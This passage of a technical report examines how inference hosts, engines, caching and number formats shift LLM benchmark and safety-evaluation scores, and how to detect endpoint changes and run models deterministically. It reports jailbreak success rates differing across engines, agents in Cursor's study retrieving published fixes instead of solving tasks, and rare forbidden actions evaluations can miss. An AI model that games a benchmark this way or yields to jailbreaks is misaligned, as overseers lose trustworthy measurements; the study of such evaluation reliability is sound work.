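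Epoch AI, a research institute, ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, four times each. Epoch's *Why benchmarking is hard* identifies the host as the biggest source of variation in scores, especially for open models. Some hosts cut answers off at a shorter length than they advertised, even when the request set a higher limit. Others returned empty answers or rejected requests because of rate limits. Newer models such as GLM-4.6 fared noticeably worse than established ones such as Qwen3. Epoch counted a request that still failed after three retries as a wrong answer, so the score gaps between hosts partly reflect the hosts' reliability. Epoch normally resolves such errors before publishing a model's score.

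One of the faults arose between a router and a host. OpenRouter did not correctly pass gpt-oss's reasoning effort setting to Amazon Bedrock, and the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. An evaluator who tested only "high" would have had no reason to suspect a fault. Testing two levels would have exposed it, and counting output tokens might have too. Artificial Analysis found that the lowest-scoring hosts of gpt-oss-120b and GLM-5.2 produced roughly half as many output tokens as the reference.

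A model can also behave differently across hosts even when all its tool calls follow the required format. In Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, a test from November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking made 1,958 tool calls on the official API and 1,703 at the host Fireworks, or 13 percent fewer, and every call at both was valid. The test ran at a temperature of 1.0, so some variation was expected, but on Moonshot's own faster service the model made 1,984 calls, only 1 percent more than on its standard one.

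Individual verdicts can also differ between routes. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a study of language models as judges, sent the same prompts to gpt-oss-120b by two routes with greedy decoding. The verdicts agreed in 217 of 279 cases (78 percent). Some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between reruns.

### Detecting silent changes

An endpoint that returns log-probabilities gives away more per request than one that returns only text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the log-probabilities of the likeliest first tokens. These fluctuate from request to request, partly because of load-dependent batching, so the team compared averages from two periods:

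*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*āᵢ*⁽¹⁾ − *āᵢ*⁽²⁾|

where *āᵢ* is the average log-probability of token *i* in each period and *n* is the number of tokens. To see whether *S* is larger than chance would produce, a permutation test shuffles the samples between the two periods many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an *S* at least as large. In laboratory tests, this could detect a model that had undergone a single step of fine-tuning.

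For the live endpoints, the team used a stricter rule that required *S* to exceed 1.0 and be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, and none in 19 OpenAI endpoints. The overall rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes come at a constant rate, an average endpoint has a 7 percent chance of changing during a one-month evaluation and a 35 percent chance over six months. When the team asked about some of the changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not give details.

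The method can't distinguish a new model from a new GPU or library. It also needs log-probabilities, which only 23 percent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned. Tests that use border inputs, where the top tokens are nearly tied, don't need log-probabilities, and Chauvin and colleagues found at least one such input on 78 percent of 131 endpoints. But if a host installed batch-invariant kernels, the near-ties would always resolve the same way, and the test could report a change even though the weights were the same.

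Both methods check only the first token of the reply to a very short prompt, so they cannot detect output limits, shortened contexts or badly parsed tool calls, the faults that reduce hosts' accuracy the most. For this reason, Moonshot's current checks for hosts of its models include long mathematics answers, image questions, tool calls and a coding task. The full set takes about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers. An evaluator can do something similar on a small scale by adding a few long prompts and tool-using tasks to the daily test.

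Some APIs also return a system fingerprint, a code that the provider assigns to its current configuration. A new code is a good reason to rerun the baseline. If the code is unchanged, that is weaker evidence that the configuration stayed the same, because the evaluator can't check which changes would produce a new code.

### Testing whether two endpoints match

Model Equality Testing, a method by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, compares longer answers. In the version that Chauvin and colleagues used, it takes 25 prompts and 50-token answers at a temperature of 1. It scores the similarity *k* of two answers by how many token positions match, and then calculates

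*MMD*² = E[*k*(*x*, *x′*)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y′*)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)]

where *x* and *x′* are answers from one endpoint and *y* and *y′* are answers from the other. If both endpoints have the same distribution of answers, pairs from different endpoints are as similar as pairs from the same one, and the expression is zero. The test needs no log-probabilities, but it misses many small changes. In the 2025 comparison, its chance of ranking a slightly altered model as more suspicious than an unaltered one was 67 percent, against 92 percent for log-probabilities.

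A significant result shows that the endpoints differ, but not which one serves the model faithfully. A non-significant one may only mean that the sample was too small. To judge faithfulness, the evaluator needs a trusted copy of the model, which takes hardware and careful setup to run. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* lists eight Nvidia B300 GPUs for Kimi K3, along with the engine version and launch settings. The published weights alone are not enough. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes the results as "broken" when a developer first ran Kimi K2 in vLLM to reproduce the official API's tool calling. Epoch AI notes that even with a sound copy, tests for compressed weights require knowledge of the host's engine and control of settings such as the seed, which not every host offers. For a closed model, nobody outside the company can make a trusted copy.

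### When the model has been retired

If a retired model's weights are public, an evaluator can still download and run them, but without the old host's software. If the new score differs from the original, the cause may therefore be either an error in the original or the change of set-up. Sending requests to the old endpoint is not a reliable alternative, because they may reach a successor model, as they did at Together.

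For a retired closed model, only the saved outputs are left. Evaluators can score them again with a corrected program, or compare them item by item with another model's answers. They cannot ask a new question, or find out whether one alarming answer was typical or the product of a faulty server. Repeated answers to the important questions, collected on different days while the endpoint still works, are the only way to settle that later. (What else to save is a matter for "What to record and what audits should require".)

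## Judging dangerous-capability and safety results

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. Developers compare the result with a threshold, and a model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards. A software change that moves the score by three points could therefore affect whether a company releases a model, while the same change on an ordinary benchmark might reorder a leaderboard.

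### What follows from crossing a threshold

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way. Google also sets alert thresholds, which should flag a model before it reaches a critical level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually includes tighter security for the weights and limits on misuse. If the model is far from the critical level, Google may move the alert threshold instead.

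Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the company's announcement on August 7, 2026, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which it had not yet released. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. The decision drew on expert assessments as well as test results.

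No published study seems to have repeated an evaluation of this kind on the same model, changing only the engine, kernels or number format, and reported whether the threshold decision changed. The nearest evidence comes from jailbreak tests, tool-use tasks and coding benchmarks.

### Jailbreaks on different engines

Pape and colleagues ran JailbreakBench, a set of prompts meant to elicit harmful answers that a model should refuse, on two of the models they studied. For DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, the attack success rate differed by 8.9 percentage points between the engines with the highest and lowest rates. The rate in vLLM was 51.8 percent and varied by only 1.1 points across seeds, so ordinary reruns can't explain the gap between engines. Llama 3.1 8B resisted the attacks on every engine, and only 2 percent succeeded in vLLM.

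If one engine gave a jailbreak rate of 51.8 percent and no two engines differed by more than 8.9 points, every engine's rate was between 42.9 and 60.7 percent. The DeepSeek model is therefore easy to jailbreak on every engine, and much easier than Llama. But if models had to score below 50 percent to be accepted, it might pass or fail depending on the engine.

The cause of the 8.9-point gap on the jailbreak test is unknown, because Pape and colleagues looked for causes only on the mathematics and science benchmarks. An extra start token and a repetition penalty explained the largest differences on those benchmarks, and either could also affect refusals. Until someone repeats the jailbreak test with those settings matched, the gap is evidence that the engines differ as installed, but it can't be attributed to rounding. Whatever its cause, the gap is a problem for a developer who tests a model's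 refusals in one engine and serves customers with another.

### A tool-using agent with caching on and off

An agent is a model that repeatedly calls tools and reads their results until it finishes a task. Patodiya (2026), in *Same Request, Different Answer*, tested how prefix caching affects agents on 80 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, in which a model operates simulated software over several turns. Each attempt took about ten requests on average. Patodiya used greedy decoding and sent one request at a time, so neither sampling nor other users' requests could cause differences.

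With caching off, every repeat was identical in all ten configurations tested, down to the log-probability of each token. Turning caching on changed many of the agent's paths. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B in llama.cpp:

| Comparison | 16-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks, repeated with caching off | 0% changed | 0% changed |
| Agent tasks, caching on against off | 36.2% | 75.0% |
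| The same, averaged over ten task orders | 37.4% | 82.5% |
| Single mathematics questions, caching on against off | 3.5% | 45.4% |

In vLLM, which ran only in bf16, caching changed 62.5 percent of paths for the same model and 53.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. A path counts as changed if any token differs, so some of these agents may have taken the same actions but described them differently.

Caching changed more paths with four-bit weights mainly because it disturbed the logits more. The typical change in the gap between the top two tokens rose from 0.028 with 16-bit weights to 0.16, while near-ties were about as common. When Patodiya converted the four-bit weights back to 16 bits and ran them with the ordinary kernels, caching changed only 33.4 percent of paths. Most of the extra sensitivity therefore came from llama.cpp's kernels for compressed weights, and other engines may behave differently.

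An agent's path could also depend on earlier tasks. By default, llama.cpp has a second cache that stores whole conversations and reuses the most similar one. Repeating the four-bit run changed 31 of the 80 paths with both caches on, but only one with the second cache off. When Patodiya restored the cache to a known state before each task, the results repeated exactly. If a replay doesn't reproduce something alarming that an agent did during an evaluation, the original record may still be correct, because the replay may have started with different cache contents.

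The effect of these changes on scores is less clear. The agents completed between 1.2 and 18.8 percent of the tasks, too few for a useful comparison. Across all configurations, they completed 12 tasks only with caching on and 7 only with it off. On the mathematics questions, the verdict changed in 20 of 1,300 comparisons, 13 in favour of caching and 7 against, a split that could be due to chance.

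### Why agents amplify small differences

An agent makes more choices than a model answering one question, so rounding has more chances to change something. If each request had a 3.5 percent chance of changing, as the 16-bit mathematics questions did, ten independent requests would have a 1 − 0.965¹⁰ = 30 percent chance of at least one changing. That is a little below the 37.4 percent Patodiya observed, but the two tasks differ enough to make the comparison rough.

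Tools then enlarge the change. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, describe an agent's history as a text that grows with every step. If *Cₖ* is the text the model reads at step *k*, *Gₖ* is what it writes and *Rₖ* is what the tool returns, then the next step starts from

*Cₖ*₊₁ = *Cₖ* + *Gₖ* + *Rₖ*

where + means joining the texts end to end. A different word in *Gₖ* may have little effect by itself. But if it leads to a different command, *Rₖ* can be an entirely different file or error message, and the two runs then work from different information.

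One example comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems in which hidden tests check the agent's fix. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens about a problem in the web framework Django. Then one run continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". In the first run, the agent guessed a file's location and searched only that file. It was the right file, but the agent put its new code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, the agent searched the whole directory, looked at more of the code and solved the problem.

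In a cyberattack test, an agent might also lock an account or crash the target, which it can't undo later in the run. Agents can recover from other changes, for instance by trying a second search if the first finds nothing, so a different path doesn't always lead to a different outcome.

### Rerunning the same agent

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how often outcomes change. They ran three models with two scaffolds (the programs that give an agent its instructions and tools) and repeated each full test ten times, both at temperature zero and at the developers' recommended temperatures. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. At temperature zero, Qwen3-32B's score with one scaffold ranged from 19.8 to 25.2 percent, a difference of 27 problems.

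In the study, temperature zero never reduced the spread between runs. It delayed the first difference, in one case from a median of token 5 to token 56, but tasks run to thousands of tokens, so the runs could still diverge over the rest of the task. These figures include any variation from the tools and test machines, which the study didn't measure separately from the model's.

Temperature zero also lowered the score of DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding. It solved 31.4 percent of the problems at a temperature of 1.0 and 20.4 percent at zero. An evaluator who chose temperature zero to get a stable result would have underestimated the model by 11 points and gained no stability. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, underestimating a model is a more serious error than overestimating it.

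A simple check can miss this variation. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), a study of tool use in Polish, first tested greedy decoding on a single-call task and got identical output. In the full study, paired runs with the same prompt and tools used the same number of steps and tokens in only 46 of 60 cases for one model, 32 for another and 31 for a third. The paper describes this as consistent with GPU rounding differences but did not test the cause. The rerun control for an agent therefore has to be a complete agent task.

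Scores on a single task can vary much more between runs than an average over 500 tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reset its environment to the same state before each run. Qwen still scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another.

The number of reruns needed to detect a software effect depends on its size. For a difference of δ points between two set-ups whose scores have a run-to-run standard deviation of σ, the number of runs of each is about

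*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, the median standard deviation was 1.5 points. At that level, four runs on each engine would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a three-point effect of a new engine at the 5 percent significance level. A test with 100 tasks instead of 500 would have a standard deviation about √5 times as large, so it would need 20 runs on each engine.

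### Time limits, memory limits and broken environments

Moving an agent evaluation to new infrastructure often changes more than the numerical calculations. Under a fixed time limit, for example, an agent can generate more tokens on a faster engine. At the speeds Pape and colleagues measured for Qwen3 30B, a 20-minute limit allows at most about 15,000 tokens with transformers and 165,000 with SGLang, before counting tool time. The agent could get a much lower score on the slower engine even if both engines produced identical logits. A container with too little memory can also stop a correct program before it finishes.

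Upgrades often combine such changes. In February 2026, Epoch AI gave its version of the coding test a new scaffold, new environments and new token limits. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the models it reran scored significantly higher. Because these changes came together, readers can't attribute the higher scores to any one of them. Epoch AI gave the test a new version number and left the older results out of its main chart, which keeps readers from mistaking the upgrade for progress in the models.

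The largest old and new scores come from a change in what the agents could reach. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, examined SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same type. It found that 63 percent of the successful solutions by Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the published fix instead of working it out. Cursor then sealed the projects' version histories and restricted internet access:

| Model | Open environment | Sealed environment |
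|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% |

Tasks can also be missing from a test run or impossible to solve. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure trouble. If a model solved 70 percent of those 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8 to 71.4 percent. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. If 30 percent of the tasks in a capability test were impossible, a model would have to solve about 71 percent of the others to reach a 50 percent threshold.

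Even the final calculation can change a result. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in how METR fitted this number lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent.

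To separate these causes from rounding, an evaluator can replay the commands from a saved run in the old and new environments without calling the model. If a command now returns an error or times out, the environment has changed. Counting timeouts, memory failures and failed tool calls in each set of runs will show whether limits explain the new score. Running a known solution to every task also helps. The Polish study did this before using any GPU time, checking that an ideal sequence of actions passed and that giving up was scored as a failure. Comparing logits is worthwhile only after these checks.

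### A score close to the threshold

Suppose an evaluation has 100 tasks and a threshold of 50 percent, and a model's true success rate is 48 percent. If every task is an independent attempt with that chance of success, the probability of scoring at or above the threshold is

P(*X* ≥ 50) = Σ C(100, *k*) × 0.48ᵏ × 0.52¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 50 to 100, ≈ 0.38

If a new engine adds three points, the true rate is 51 percent and the probability rises to 62 percent. The likeliest outcome has changed from staying below the threshold to crossing it. The same three points matter much less when the model is further away:

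| True rate on the old engine | Chance of reaching 50% | Chance if the new engine adds 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 2.7% | 9.5% |
| 48% | 38% | 62% |
| 60% | 98% | over 99% |

Repeating the test on one engine reduces chance variation but not the engine's effect, so the result depends more on which engine was used. With five independent attempts at each task, the model with a true rate of 48 percent would have a 20 percent chance of averaging at least 50 percent, and the new engine would raise that chance to 69 percent.

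Treating all tasks as equally hard also understates the engine's influence on a fixed set of tasks. Suppose the model always solves 40 of them, never solves 44, and has an even chance on each of the other 16. Its average score is still 48, but its chance of reaching 50 is only 23 percent. If the new engine lets it reliably solve three of the 44 tasks it never solved before, that chance rises to 77 percent.

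The "true rate" is an average over many runs in one particular set-up, and software affects the results in every set-up. For a model behind an API, the relevant inference engine is the one that serves customers. Anyone can run open weights on any engine, so for open-weight models the evaluator should care about the highest rate found on any engine and confirmed by repeated runs.

Setting an alert threshold below the real one protects against much of this uncertainty. With an alert at 40 percent, the model with a true rate of 48 percent would trigger it 96 percent of the time. If a software change lowered the rate by three points, the model would still trigger the alert 87 percent of the time. However, some models that turn out to be less capable would also trigger it and need a closer assessment.

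### Software compared with tools, prompts and attempts

Other choices usually move the scores of agents by more than rounding does. The next table puts the reported effects side by side. They come from different tests and models, so only large differences between rows mean much:

| What changed | Test | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, over ten runs | SWE-bench Verified | 2.2 to 6.0 points |
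| Inference engine | Jailbreak success, DeepSeek model | 8.9 points |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1.0 | SWE-bench Verified, DeepSWE-preview | 11.0 points |
| Access to old fixes and the internet | SWE-bench Pro, two models | 14.1 and 20.7 points |
| Attempts, from one to five | SWE-bench Verified | up to 24.9 points |
| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified, Devstral-2 | 28.4 points |

In the scaffold row, Devstral-2, a coding model from Mistral, solved 63.8 percent of the problems with one scaffold and 35.4 percent with the other, both at temperature zero. A scaffold supplies both the prompt and the tools, so the comparison doesn't show how much either contributed. The effect also varies by model. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5.4 models scored higher with OpenAI's Codex tool than with a scaffold limited to terminal commands. But METR's *Measuring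 time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither Claude Code nor Codex gave Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 a longer time horizon than METR's own scaffolds did.

When a model gets several attempts at a task, the score counts the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 percent of problems in one attempt with its own training scaffold, 52.9 percent in at least one of five attempts, and 15.5 percent in all five. The at-least-one measure is closer to the situation of an attacker who can retry until something works, and the all-five measure is more relevant to a company that needs a safeguard to work every time.

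An evaluator with a limited budget therefore has more to gain from better tools and more attempts than from fp32. The evaluator still needs to keep the software fixed while making those improvements, or they won't know what raised the score.

### Fragile and sturdy conclusions

Some safety conclusions could easily change with the software, while others would survive any effect of the size reported so far. This ranking runs from the most fragile to the sturdiest:

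| Conclusion | Effect of a software change |
|---|---|
| "The model never does this" | A small rise in a rare behaviour can overturn it |
| "The model is just below the threshold", from a small test | Two or three tasks can reverse it |
| "This safeguard is two points better than that one" | The gap is within the range of ordinary reruns |
| "The model is far below the threshold" | Only a very large effect, such as a broken environment, would matter |
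| "The model did this once" | A later failure doesn't erase a verified success |

Claims that a behaviour is absent are the first to check, because a test can miss a behaviour the model has. If a model takes a forbidden action in 1 percent of runs, there is a 37 percent chance that 100 runs will contain no cases. If a different inference engine raises the rate to 3 percent, that chance falls to 5 percent. Two evaluators using different engines could therefore honestly report "never" and "sometimes" for the same weights. Even on one engine, finding no cases in 100 independent runs only rules out rates above about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Monitors that read a model's activations add uncertainty because their classifications of individual conversations can also change between runs.

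A single success is much stronger evidence. If an agent writes a working exploit once, evaluators can test it separately, and it will work whatever the model does in the next run. They still have to check how the agent succeeded, because an agent that found a published answer, as many did in Cursor's study, hasn't shown that it could produce one itself. One success is also weak evidence of how often the model would succeed.

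A safety conclusion can hold even when the measurement behind it is imprecise. METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. It still judged the model a low-risk improvement over its predecessor for the two threats it considered, automated AI research and models operating outside human control. METR also based this judgement on manually scored tasks, other benchmarks and the absence of risky changes in training. If a software difference shifted the time-horizon estimate by 10 or 20 percent, the estimate would still be well inside METR's range.

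## Running a model deterministically

An evaluator who controls the hardware can remove much of the variation between runs. The methods range from settings that make one machine repeat its results to special kernels that give the same results on several types of GPU. None keeps results the same after every change of software or hardware.

### Seeds and deterministic flags

A seed fixes the random draws used in sampling. PyTorch's deterministic setting, `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)`, avoids operations whose order of addition depends on timing, and raises an error if an operation has no deterministic alternative. Together they usually make a run repeatable if the same machine processes the same batches, but a different batch shape can still change the results.

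Some kernels can produce different results from identical runs. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) ran Qwen3-8B on an H100 with greedy decoding and a batch size of one. With the default attention kernel, from Nvidia's cuDNN library, repeated runs of one prompt gave two or three different texts. At token 280, one logit moved from 24.625 to 24.5, a single bf16 step, and the leading token changed. With that kernel turned off, every repeat was identical. The rule that the same batch gives the same bits therefore has exceptions, so repeatability is worth testing on each new machine.

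Sampling needs extra care on a shared server. LMSYS notes that PyTorch's usual sampling function is not repeatable when batches change. SGLang's deterministic mode instead chooses the token with the highest value of

*zᵢ*/*T* + *gᵢ*

where *zᵢ* is the logit, *T* the temperature and *gᵢ* random noise from a Gumbel distribution, which SGLang calculates from the request's seed. With this noise, each token wins with exactly its softmax probability. However, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that the seeded answers changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p sampling. They repeated when every request simply sampled with a temperature. An evaluator should therefore avoid mixing sampling methods on one server.

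### Fixing the shape of the batch

The simplest way to stop batch size from affecting results is to process one request at a time, but that leaves most of a GPU idle. A faster method is to pad every batch to the same shape. *CoRun* (2026) points out that the kernels then only have to be position-invariant, meaning that a request gets the same result in any row of a batch of fixed size. Most fast kernels already have this property. The exceptions include attention kernels that split a request's stored keys and the ring all-reduce that sums results from several GPUs.

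Qi and colleagues pad each prompt to a fixed width, a multiple of 64 tokens, and always use the same number of rows in each batch. They tested whether changing the other prompts in a batch changed the output of five dense models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. With ordinary padding, where the longest prompt sets the width, the generated text stayed the same in only 53 percent of comparisons. With fixed padding, the text and every bit of the 20 highest logits always stayed the same. The method took 0.5 to 0.8 percent longer than ordinary batching in PyTorch.

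This suits interpretability work because it needs no new kernels and runs in the same PyTorch code the researcher uses to read activations. The guarantee holds only while the number of rows and the padded width stay the same.

### Batch-invariant kernels

A server with a changing load can't always keep one batch shape, so it needs kernels that add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. This matters most for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention.

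The usual normalisation step, RMSNorm, divides each entry of a token's activation by the root mean square of all its entries:

*yᵢ* = *gᵢxᵢ* / √((1/*d*) Σⱼ *xⱼ*² + ε)

Here *d* is the number of entries, *gᵢ* a learned weight and ε a small constant. Only the sum over *j* depends on the order of addition. When a batch has many tokens, each GPU core can process a whole token. When it has only a few, a fast kernel may split each sum among several cores, while a batch-invariant kernel can keep one core per token and leave the other cores idle. This slows the computation only slightly because the sums are short.

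Matrix multiplication loses more speed, because small batches benefit from split-K, which divides each long sum among several cores. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that split-K made five typical multiplications 1.9 to 5.6 times as fast with a batch of 32.

A batch-invariant kernel can still use split-K if the number of pieces it splits each sum into doesn't depend on the batch. Cooper and colleagues set that number from the length of the sum alone and add the pieces in a fixed order. In their tests, this gave the same bits at every batch size up to 64. Above 64, their software switches to other settings and the bits change. Choosing the fastest settings for each batch size instead would cut multiplication time by 5 to 25 percent for batches of up to 16 on two of their three GPUs.

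Attention is the hardest operation to make deterministic, for two reasons. First, each request adds only one new token per decode step, but that token may attend to 100,000 earlier ones. Keeping the GPU busy then often requires splitting the stored keys and values among many cores, which is called split-KV. Second, the sum grows with every token, and the engine may have processed the earlier tokens in prefill, in decode or during a previous request.

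SGLang's deterministic mode turns off splitting in FlashAttention-3 and uses fixed-size pieces in other attention libraries. A fixed size works better than a fixed number of pieces, which would move every boundary as the text grew. With 2,048-token pieces, a 10,000-token text has boundaries at 2,048, 4,096, 6,144 and 8,192, and they stay there as the text grows. SGLang also has to cut long prompts at multiples of 2,048 tokens during prefill. When only 2,192 tokens of a prompt would fit in a chunk, it now takes 2,048 and leaves the rest for the next chunk.

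DeepSeek uses two attention kernels (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). The first processes each text on a single core, which is efficient while all the cores have work. But on a GPU with 114 cores, 120 equal jobs take two rounds, and 108 cores are idle in the second round. The other kernel therefore splits each leftover text across several cores, while adding the numbers in the same order as the first kernel.

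Even when every kernel is batch-invariant, the engine may switch kernels as the batch grows. Xin and colleagues found that only some of the alternatives give bit-identical results. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, all 18 tuned settings for the expert layers gave identical results. In another test, changing only the tile width in an attention kernel changed 31 of 32 log-probabilities. Deterministic modes avoid this problem by using one conservative kernel per operation.

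### What deterministic modes cost

Thinking Machines' original kernels made generation 61.5 percent slower, according to LMSYS. Later measurements vary widely with the model and the load:

| Software | Model and hardware | Time compared with the normal mode |
|---|---|---|
| SGLang, September 2025 | Qwen3-8B, one H200 | 1.24 to 1.46 times, average 1.34 |
| SGLang, 2026 | Llama-3.1-8B, one H100 | 1.39 to 1.49 times |
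| SGLang, 2026 | Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, four H100s | 1.6 to 6.3 times |
| vLLM 0.26.0, 2026 | The same two models, four H100s | 2.8 to 10.3 times |

The first row comes from LMSYS and covers two attention libraries. The others come from Xin and colleagues, and the last two give the time per output token. The highest figures in those two rows come from overloaded servers, where requests arrived faster than the deterministic mode could answer them, so the queue kept growing. An evaluator running a fixed set of questions can avoid this overload. Xin and colleagues' results imply that SGLang's deterministic mode kept about 83 to 86 percent of the normal throughput for such offline work on Llama-3.1-8B.

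The slowdown can also affect users who don't need determinism. In a test by Gond and colleagues, adding one deterministic request to a batch forced the whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56 percent. Their alternative, LLM-42, generates all tokens with the ordinary kernels, then recomputes the tokens for deterministic requests in a fixed shape and discards any text after a mismatch. This makes sense when few requests need determinism, but Xin and colleagues found it about four to five times as slow as their own method when every request needed it.

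The Detent method keeps the fast kernels and fixes only the few settings that would otherwise let the batch affect which kernel the engine chooses. With Detent, each output token took 1.01 to 1.22 times as long as normal. The settings have to suit the workload. In the worst case, settings tuned for short chats took 4.2 times as long on long documents as settings tuned for long documents.

Deterministic modes don't seem to make models less accurate. On GSM8K, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored between 93.7 and 94.0 percent in SGLang's normal mode at three levels of load, and 93.6 percent in its deterministic mode. Changing the load in normal mode altered the text of 790 of the 1,319 responses and the final answer to 33 questions, while in deterministic mode it altered neither the text nor the final answers.

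### Supported models and hardware

vLLM's mode is still in beta, but it covers far more hardware than it did at first. An early edition of vLLM's *Batch Invariance* required an Nvidia H100 or newer. The current edition of *Batch Invariance* also lists Nvidia GPUs back to the A100's generation, AMD's Instinct GPUs and Intel GPUs, and a separate edition covers Huawei's Atlas A2 and A3. The developers have tested it on models including Llama 3, gpt-oss, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, and both dense and mixture-of-experts versions of Qwen3. It works when a model is spread over several GPUs, except for some unusual layer sizes.

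SGLang's deterministic mode supported only dense models in September 2025, and its results were repeatable on one or two GPUs but not on more than two. The version that Xin and colleagues tested in 2026 passed all their greedy-decoding checks on four GPUs, with both a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model, but answers sampled with a fixed seed still changed when a batch mixed sampling methods. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* says the mode also works with prefix caching, CUDA graphs and sampling.

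Evaluators still need to test a "batch-invariant" setting on their own machines. Yang, In and Zhang (2025) report in *Batch-invariance* that vLLM's first version of the setting failed on every small model they tested, though they did not test the model its developers had used. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* describes a more recent vLLM test that failed intermittently on Nvidia's L4 and passed on other hardware.

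Xin and colleagues' test is worth copying. They run a request at temperature zero, then change the other requests in its batch, move it to another row, or change how much of its prompt is already cached. Each time, they compare the first 16 log-probabilities bit by bit, because a fault can change those without changing the text.

DeepSeek, a leading developer, has adopted batch-invariant kernels throughout training and inference. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the added overhead for attention as negligible and says that its matrix multiplication matches or beats ordinary split-K in most major cases. The company also made the backward pass repeatable by giving each core its own gradient buffer and summing the buffers in a fixed order. Other hosts can serve DeepSeek's weights with different kernels, so their outputs aren't guaranteed to be batch-invariant.

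### Computing in fp32

An evaluator can also make rounding errors so small that they rarely change a token, instead of fixing the order of addition. Yuan and colleagues report that running a model entirely in fp32 roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with bf16. Their LayerCast scheme uses less memory than full fp32 because it stores the weights of the large matrix multiplications in bf16. It converts each layer's weights to fp32 just before multiplying, and does all the arithmetic in fp32. If the model was published in bf16, this scheme loses no precision in the weights.

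LayerCast uses 34 percent less memory than full fp32. If fp32 uses twice as much memory as bf16, LayerCast uses about 1.3 times as much as bf16. With LayerCast, the Qwen reasoning model scored 43.3 percent on AIME'24 in all six combinations of batch size and GPU count, as it did in fp32. On MATH500, fewer than 3.4 percent of that model's answers diverged. LayerCast saves little time, because the GPU still has to read a full fp32 copy of each layer's weights.

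Neither method guarantees identical text. Cooper and colleagues explain why with the logit gap between the two leading tokens. For small gaps, the share of tokens with a gap below *x* is about ρ*x*, with ρ between 0.06 and 0.17. If changing the GPU shifts the gap by Δ, the chance that a token flips is roughly

*p* ≈ ½ρ|Δ|

The factor of one half is included because only a shift towards the runner-up can reverse the order. In bf16, the median shift was 0.063. With ρ at 0.1, *p* is about 0.003, and a 1,000-token answer has a 96 percent chance of changing. LayerCast reduced the shift to about 0.00003, which lowers that chance to 0.15 percent, or about 4 percent for a 30,000-token answer. Increasing precision tenfold makes flips ten times rarer but never eliminates them.

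### Agreement across types of GPU

Batch-invariant kernels usually fix the order of addition on only one type of GPU. Another type may use different kernels, and its tensor cores, which do most matrix arithmetic, may round differently internally. To avoid this, Cooper and colleagues built ReproFuse, which does fp32 arithmetic on the GPU's ordinary cores, where the IEEE standard fixes every bit of each result. It also uses the same settings on every GPU instead of letting the software pick the fastest ones. In a test across three types of GPU, such automatic tuning picked the same settings for only three of nine multiplications.

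They compared ReproFuse with LayerCast on an A100, an L40S and an H100. All seven of their test multiplications gave identical bits on the three GPUs with ReproFuse, and none did with LayerCast. They then ran three models on four benchmarks:

| Method | Answers whose text differed between GPUs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary bf16 | 31 to 100%, depending on model and benchmark |
| LayerCast | 0 to 0.51% |
| ReproFuse | 0 in 11 of 12 cases, 0.08% in the other |

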